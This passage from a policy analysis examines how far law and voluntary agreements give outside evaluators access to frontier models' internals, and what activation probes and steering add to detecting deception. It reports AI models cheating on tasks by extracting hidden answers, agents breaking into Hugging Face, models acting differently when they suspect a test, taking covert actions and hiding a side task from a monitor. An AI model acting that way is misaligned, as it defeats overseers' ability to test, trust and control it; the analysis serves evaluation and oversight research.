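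How much access the Code requires depends on the phrase "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", where the purpose is to assess or reduce systemic risk. An evaluator would struggle to show that gradients were necessary to test whether a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, but would have a better case when testing whether the model is hiding that ability. The lab makes the first judgement, however, and the appendix directs it to consider the security risks of deeper access. It could decide that activations are appropriate for its own staff but too risky for outside evaluators, since the Code requires adequate access for both groups but not equal access.

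Before release, the lab must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the access its own team and the external evaluators each received, or arrange for the evaluators to report theirs directly. If the lab's team had used a suppressed version of the model and the evaluators had not, a truthful and reasonably detailed report would show this. The AI Office could then consider a request under Article 92, though the evaluators might still not know that the version existed.

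The exception for similarly safe models deserves more suspicion. A lab can use it only if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, finds that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and knows of no difference between the two that could materially increase the risk. A model that underperforms on purpose could meet the second condition, and a lab that has never looked inside its models is more likely to meet the third. The Code provides some protection against this by requiring the lab to run the benchmarks under the ordinary rules for evaluations, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and justify the comparison to the AI Office. Still, the lab decides, at least at first, whether outsiders test the model at all.

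Those ordinary rules may indirectly require labs to use model internals. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and underperforming, and it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If Apollo Research is right about what now counts as state of the art, a lab that has signed the Code would struggle to defend a test that didn't account for evaluation awareness.

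A lab that didn't use interpretability would still have some arguments. The appendix names more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and careful prompting, all of which a lab can use without reading an activation. The Code's opening principles also allow a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. The lab could argue that more realistic tests deal with evaluation awareness better than steering does, which may turn out to be true. It must be able to justify its choice to the AI Office on request. For now, the Code comes closer to a use duty than to a rule that every lab must use interpretability.

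The Code also requires labs to disclose information, mostly to the regulator. In its Model Report, a lab must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. This might well cover the probes that didn't work, but the Code does not specifically require a probe's training examples or its rate of false alarms. The lab has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

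The Code does not bind labs as a statute does, because they choose whether to sign it, and a lab that does not sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Even full adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Fines apply to breaches of the Act, so a lab that withheld activations from external evaluators would risk one only if the Commission concluded that the lab's evaluation no longer satisfied Article 55. AI for Less Suffering, a website that keeps an extract of the Commission's page on the Code, lists Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed the safety and security chapter. Meta publicly declined to sign in 2025.

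### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This duty requires disclosure but not access to model internals, so a lab could meet it by truthfully reporting that outsiders had queried its model for a week.

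After amendments in 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires labs to describe their practices but gives external evaluators no right to examine a model's internals.

Illinois's SB 315 brings in outside auditors from 2028. How much access any auditor can demand depends on what they have to assess. An auditor checking whether a lab kept the promises in its published framework needs to see internals only where the lab promised to study them, while one judging whether the lab's safeguards are good enough can argue for much more access.

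Two other Californian bills proposed rules for evaluators. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither proposal would have given evaluators a right to access a model's activations. California's legislature finished voting on bills for its two-year session on 31 August 2026, and any bill that had not passed by then must be reintroduced.

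The federal government has tried to stop states from legislating on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so labs still have to comply with these laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

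### The FRONTIER Act

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. The lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

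The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check. One is an annual audit, for which every large developer would hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would have access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. An unreleased model is presumably a system, and its activations are information, so the wording is broad enough to cover white-box work.

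The bill limits auditors' access to what is "reasonably necessary". If a lab promises in its framework to test for deception with probes, the auditor needs to see the probes and probably to rerun them. If the lab promises only behavioural tests, it can argue that activations are irrelevant to whether it kept its word. Labs therefore have a reason to promise little, because promising more would expose more of their models to auditors. The bill partly counters this by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks. That official would decide whether the requirements include any study of internals.

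The lab could also require auditors to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. These conditions suit document review better than experiments. For instance, an evaluator who wanted to train a probe would need the lab to provide space on its servers for the activations.

Very large developers would face a second check, by an "independent verification organisation" that the Under Secretary licenses. This organisation would judge whether the lab's framework and safeguards are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether the lab kept its promises, and it justifies deeper access. The lab would have to grant timely access on request, and any security conditions would have to be narrowly tailored. The assessment report would have to record any material limits the lab placed on access, so the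 regulator might at least learn of a refusal to share activations.

The licensing rules may matter more than the access clause. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan of its intended methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. It could lose the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. This is a "state of the art" clause for evaluators instead of labs. If probes became a normal way to detect deception, an organisation that only sent queries would risk its licence, and it would have strong grounds to tell the lab that access to activations was reasonably necessary.

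The bill would require labs to publish a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments and how far third parties were involved. The report would not have to describe the methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. But the bill would forbid a lab to knowingly give a false impression in the report, except in statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that tried a hundred probes and published only the one that happened to give the best result might violate that clause.

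The bill would require labs to report within 72 hours if a model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The requirement excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out. A lab would therefore probably not have to report under this rule if it used steering in such an evaluation and found that its model behaves worse when it does not notice the test. The finding might still belong in the assessment of catastrophic risks that large developers would publish before release.

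As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. Under that version, a state could not have required auditors to examine model internals, even if Congress had not addressed the matter. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary under which stronger state laws would remain in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. Ten days later, the full text had still not been published.

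The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before House committees. At the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The new Congress begins in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. Even if it passed at once, the verification duty would probably not take effect before 2028, because the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and labs would then have a year to comply after the first organisation with the capacity to take them on is licensed.

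### Other federal texts

An older bill addresses internals more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced models to take part. If the department asked, developers would have to give it a model's code, training data and weights, along with details of its architecture and training. They could not deploy an advanced model without complying.

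For evaluators, this bill is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. A department that holds the weights can run any white-box technique for as long as it likes, without the lab watching. But there would then be a second place from which someone could steal the weights, and evaluators outside the programme would gain no access. Congress has not passed the bill, and it too will lapse in January.

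The defence authorisation act for 2026 is law, but it is directed at the Department of Defense. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess and oversee the AI models the department uses, and section 1535 sets up a committee to study where advanced AI is heading. The department may well ask its suppliers for information about their models, as any large customer can, but neither section gives external evaluators a legal right to access a lab's model internals.

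### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests unreleased models because labs agree to it, and it negotiates with them over how deep its access goes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for uses such as lending or hiring, to have a plan for explaining a system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as is technically feasible. Recipients cannot check the explanation, just as Americans who are refused credit cannot check the reasons that lenders must give them. The feasibility limit also lets companies offer less explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

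### What the law leaves out

The table classifies the main texts by the four duties.

| Text | Status, December 2026 | Duty | Who may examine internals | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Disclosure to the AI Office; use, if interpretability counts as state of the art | Under the Code, internal and external evaluators, "as appropriate" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act |
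| AI Act, Article 92, with Regulation 2026/1755 | In force | Access, on request | The Commission and its appointed experts | The same |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | Nobody outside the lab | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure | Nobody outside the lab | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Access and disclosure | Auditors and licensed organisations, where reasonably necessary | $1 million per violation per day for most breaches |
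| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not passed | Access, on request | The Department of Energy | No upper limit; at least $1 million per day |

No law or bill in the table includes a duty to understand how a model works. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because it sets an outcome for labs to achieve, but a verification organisation could find that a model's benefits outweigh its risks without anyone being able to explain how the model works.

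These texts also do not explicitly require labs to use interpretability. A lab can release a model in California without anyone having examined its activations. It can do the same in Europe if it can defend its behavioural tests as state of the art and the Commission does not ask for more. A lab that does build a probe does not have to publish the probe's training examples or error rates.

External evaluators not appointed by a regulator or a lab have no right to examine the internals of an unreleased model under any of these laws or bills. Evaluators a lab appoints under the Code can ask for activations, but the lab can reply that queries are adequate. Under access parity, the lab could not give that answer if its own team had used more than queries, but neither the European rules nor the American bills include access parity. In the hard case, external evaluators could test the suppressed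 version only if the lab offered it, or if the Commission appointed them and demanded it.

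## What labs grant without being obliged

Without a legal right to examine an unreleased model, an evaluator sees only what the lab agrees to show. If labs show enough voluntarily, a mandate would add little beyond a guarantee that they will keep doing so. In 2026 labs shared much more than before, including raw chains of thought, source code and training records. They shared activations much less than these other materials. In November OpenAI invited an outside company to study its models' internals, but that company's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

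### Access from a distance

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with both government institutes. But according to TecnoAndroid's Italian news article *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, AI companies until recently brought in outside evaluators only after training, shortly before a launch. Evaluators who arrive then have missed whatever the model did during training, and they may never see a model that the lab uses only in-house.

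METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) used inside the labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

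METR reached that conclusion even though its list of what the labs provided includes no activations. But "plausibly" is a modest claim, and METR would want evidence beyond the chain of thought to establish that a particular model has such a motive. The exercise also covered only the four labs that took part, and xAI was not one of them.

In June METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, along with raw chains of thought, a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

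METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for that last estimate. METR considered none of these figures robust. Activations would not have helped much here, since METR had already caught the cheating and the difficulty was deciding how to count it.

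Deeper access would matter more for judging the model's intentions. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed it and would probably notice something worse. If later models misbehaved less, METR would have to work out whether they had improved or had learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because the answer requires "deep access to internal systems". METR doesn't mention activations, and its argument supports opening training and monitoring records at least as much.

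### Inside the building

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for six days in all. OpenAI had at first allowed two, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so its criticisms need checking against the evaluators' own accounts.)

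The agreement limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Redwood Research says this excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication.

Even within that scope, the three investigators had too much to read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missed key details. More time and more readers would probably have helped the investigators more than activations, which would have added to the material they already could not get through.

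From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes the conditions. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

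### The pledges of September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on controlling the speed of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access to some of its systems and staff, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

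The phrase is vague, because a lab's employees don't all see the same things. METR was more exact in October, when it proposed a method for assessing unreleased models. It wrote that an outsider would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. On that reading, an outsider who studies deception should get activations if OpenAI's own deception researchers use them. This comes close to the access parity that Apollo Research wants.

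OpenAI's own plans were narrower. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) summarises a document the company published ten days after the pledge. OpenAI wanted assessors to check its safety cases (structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity) and to ask whether its training methods reward deception. But for testing safeguards it proposed "grey box access", which is presumably less than the access of an employee who builds them. Labs would also get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

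On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NDTV Profit reported that the Accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. OpenAI says it agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could assess a control by reading its documentation and trying to get past it, with far less access than an employee has.

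### Four agreements in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord, and attributes the move to political pressure. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker promise, but hopes the pilots will lead to the stronger one.

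Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals.

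The table sets these agreements beside the earlier ones.

| Engagement | Length and staff | Models and records | Internals | Employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Pilot from February 2026 | Four labs' most capable internal models; raw chain of thought; non-public information | None listed | – | Labs approved the use of non-public evidence |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Remote; published in June | Final and "railfree" versions; raw chain of thought | None listed | Written answers | OpenAI had to approve the text |
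| METR and Redwood, monitoring review | 21 July to 11 August; two researchers | Internal code and documentation | None reported | Some technical staff | Broad summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face | Six days; three researchers | Records of the agents' behaviour | None reported | Staff assigned to work with METR | Own report, noting redactions that mattered |
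| Apollo Research | Four months; six staff | Selected released and unreleased models; training data, code and records | None listed | Those OpenAI authorises | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire | – | Training runs | Signals from inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Some findings, as the work progresses |
| METR, alignment assessment | – | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | None listed | – | – |
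| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; raw chain of thought; internal tests and transcripts | None listed | None listed | Own report, but no results on internal-only models |

The November agreements give evaluators much more time and information than a test through an API. Transluce has six weeks, or 30 weekdays less the Christmas holidays, while Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days. Transluce's staff will read unpublished evaluations and many transcripts, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Charnock and colleagues put transcripts of internal tests in AL3, their deepest package.

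Most of the listed access to the models themselves is at level AL1. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send queries to checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. METR can sample checkpoints too, and Transluce can read raw chains of thought. This access is valuable, particularly because it lets evaluators see how a model changed during training. In Casper and colleagues' terms, though, OpenAI has granted more outside-the-box access than white-box access.

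That could change during the pilots, because Transluce can request more access. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If it asks for activations, its report should show whether a lab will voluntarily grant them to an evaluator who has a use for them.

### Who gets to study the internals

Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to monitor training runs. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, says the researchers will have access to internal training signals and look for known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for the results. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

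Goodfire's business gives some support to that view, because a company that hopes to sell tools to labs has less reason than a non-profit to publish something embarrassing about one of them. ITHome, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

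The work is still useful. If Goodfire finds halfway through training that a model has begun to conceal its mistakes, OpenAI can act long before an outsider could publish a report. But this arrangement is closer to the use duty than to the access duty, because the public's only independent account of what the activations show is whatever Goodfire publishes.

Apollo could use such an account, because one of the claims it will assess is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. It will have reasoning traces from training, but these may be incomplete. OpenAI says Apollo will have access to models, training data, monitoring systems, researchers and "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". A generous lab might count probes among those tools, but the agreement as announced does not oblige OpenAI to share Goodfire's findings with Apollo.

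### Who controls the report

Labs want some control over what evaluators publish because someone who has worked inside OpenAI for four months knows things a competitor would like to know. CNA reports that AI companies fear embedded staff could take such information to rivals. METR agrees that it is very reasonable for labs to check a report for accidental disclosures. The dispute is about how much more control labs should have.

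OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator in that position might also soften a draft before sending it, and readers could not tell.

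METR had more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to share. An advocacy newsletter, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, adds that the companies had no right to approve the final text. This seems sensible because a lab can protect its secrets without choosing the conclusion, though it can still weaken a conclusion by withholding the evidence for it.

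The harm a redaction does depends partly on whether readers know about it. In the Hugging Face report, METR could state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. In the monitoring review, OpenAI received the full 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and said they expected greater transparency in future.

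The November terms are better on this point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A stricter rule applies to information from employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

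Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The limit on publishing fits badly with the programme's purpose, because OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. If Transluce finds that an internal-only model deceives its evaluators, it cannot tell the public, but it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. The committee is also the final point of escalation for disputes over access and redactions.

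### How "employee-like" is the access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, Mother Jones reports. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step but believes a truly independent evaluation needs employee-level access, according to TecnoAndroid.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said colleagues "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee hesitate to bring them a complaint about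 a manager's safety decision.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

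The reply is partly fair. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under. But evaluators and labs have not agreed on what an embedded evaluator should be able to see. That helps explain why the four agreements differ so much, but it is a poor explanation for why they fall short of Altman's promise, since OpenAI does not need an industry standard to find out what its own employees can see.

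Besides the approved list, fear of dismissal may also keep employees quiet. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* recounts that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had coordinated with METR, and he wrote that OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders and most OpenAI employees cannot tell which account is right, so someone whom Apollo is allowed to interview may still say less than the agreement permits.

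## What access to internals adds to an evaluation

Apollo, METR and Transluce are starting work at OpenAI with transcripts, training records or raw chains of thought, but nobody has promised them activations. How much this limits them depends on what they are looking for. Evaluators can find some faults by asking a model enough questions, but when a fault leaves the outputs looking normal, the activations may contain evidence that questioning can't reveal. However, the tools for reading activations are unreliable, and in several experiments evaluators did better without these tools.

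### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues built their lie detectors as part of a wider study of what an auditor needs. They varied three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute, which they measured by the size of the auditor's probe. For each combination they trained new probes and scored them on held-out examples. They drew lines through the combinations that scored the same, which show how much of one resource makes up for less of another. If 1,000 queries without activations did as well as 100 with them, a lab that refused to share activations could offer the evaluator 900 more queries instead.

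The simplest task was to estimate, for each of 1,650 small classifiers, a fairness gap, the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use them, whereas access to the model's layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two average outputs, and more queries give better estimates of averages.

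Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. The evaluator sends a query, and the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input, one that gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. Probes given only the prediction scored an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, no matter how many queries they had. On average, adding the logit behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer (the one nearest the output) raised it by a further 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by another 0.05. Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even with full access the typical probe would have missed a lot of cheating.

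The researchers tested lie detection on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer scored 0.90. Probes given the last hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts, a thirtieth of the data, and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an evaluator who had the last hidden layer gained almost nothing from seeing the rest.

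These are averages, and the models differed. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. On Mistral, unlike on the other models, deeper layers kept helping and extra data could make up for missing layers.

The comparison may overstate the advantage of activations. The text-only probe received only compressed word counts from the question and reply, without word order, and could not ask follow-up questions. An evaluator might do better from text alone by having a strong language model read the reply and then questioning the model being tested again. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on what each combination of resources can achieve. They also cite earlier work in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

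A bigger problem is that all these scores come from lies of the kind the probes had trained on, where a model follows an instruction to deceive. The researchers also tried the probes on three other kinds:

- A model denies knowing something because the user has announced a harmful purpose.
- Under similar pressure, a model picks a different answer from the one it normally gives.
- A model claims the opposite of how it usually describes itself.

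With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. At 0.67, the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply two times in three. When a model changed its answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. For this kind of lie, probes did best with token probabilities, and adding activations made them slightly worse. More training data also usually made probes with activations worse on new kinds of lie, perhaps because they fit the old kind too closely.

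An evaluator examining a new model doesn't know what kind of lie to expect, so the 0.67 is probably a better guide than the 0.98 to how a deception probe would perform in practice. That score is too low to rely on the probe alone.

### Hiding the test from the model

Evaluation awareness is the main reason evaluators give for wanting activations, but one of the clearest experiments on it didn't need them. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, took covert actions, such as withholding something relevant to its task. When they removed reasoning in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The trials started from different rates, so we can't compare the sizes of the changes, but in both, o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned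 a test.

To do this, the researchers had to rewrite the chain of thought and let the model continue from there, which standard black-box access doesn't allow. They didn't have to read or change any activations. But editing the text can't remove any recognition the model didn't write down.

Steering might remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic suppressed four directions related to testing, each derived from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair described the same conversation as a test or as an ordinary exchange. Anthropic also steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as one about a train arriving and a train leaving, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

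Only one of the four directions made much difference. Suppressing it moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, in which another AI model tries to draw out bad behaviour. Most of the increase was compliance with harmful user requests or harmful standing instructions. The steered model still misbehaved less than an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did without steering.

Anthropic gives two possible interpretations of this result. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in the real world than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises malicious requests, in which case it would also suspect that real ones were tests and refuse them. Steering can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it removes the suspicion in both cases. An evaluator could learn more by comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in real attempts at misuse, which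 would require usage records rather than activations.

On other tests, Opus 4.6 hardly ever sabotaged research or resorted to blackmail, with or without steering. This is only partly reassuring, because steering did not fully remove the model's recognition that it was being tested. On the blackmail test, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and used an activation oracle to describe the activations in words. Steering nearly eliminated written remarks about being in a test. It also substantially reduced signs of this recognition in the activations, but those signs remained fairly common.

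Some of those remaining signs may be noise, because Anthropic counted a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. If the oracle wrongly mentioned one in 2% of its descriptions, and its errors were independent, this rule would count 64% of transcripts even when the model never recognised that it was being evaluated.

### What the model does not write down

Reading the chain of thought may be getting less useful. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time.

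Anthropic checked the later Claude Mythos Preview for evaluation awareness that the model didn't put in writing. It used a verbaliser, the part of a natural language autoencoder that describes activations in words. After removing audits whose scenario mentioned testing, Anthropic used the verbaliser on the activations just before each of the model's replies. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Apollo Research gives the split as 6.5% unwritten and 0.8% written. If those figures are right, someone who read only the model's text would have noticed about one case in nine.

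Anthropic also ran the verbaliser on about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions and found such signs in only seven, or 0.3%. This is useful evidence that the tool doesn't indiscriminately flag conversations as tests. But being real isn't the only way coding sessions differ from audits, and Anthropic points out that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes, such as those with a user in distress or a request for weapons material.

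Anthropic also built an evaluation-awareness probe from prompts that called a situation a test and prompts that did not, but it gave weaker support. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions, so either one of the tools is often wrong or they measure different things. The system card's four worked examples are cases where the two tools agreed, so they are probably among the most convincing.

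The steering results for Mythos Preview resemble those for Opus 4.6. Suppressing internal directions connected with testing in an early version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour, again mostly help with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even after steering. Anthropic also saw no obvious differences in alignment scores on the scenarios that produced the most awareness of testing that the model did not put in writing.

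Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box evaluation. This assumption is a sensible precaution in a test of deception, and the o3 result shows the effect can be large. But it goes beyond the evidence from Claude models, where the effect was moderate for misuse and small or absent for most of the other behaviour Anthropic measured. Apollo also reports that Anthropic later used natural language autoencoders and found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time. Unless the tests were the same, that figure doesn't show an increase over Mythos Preview.

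### Blind contests

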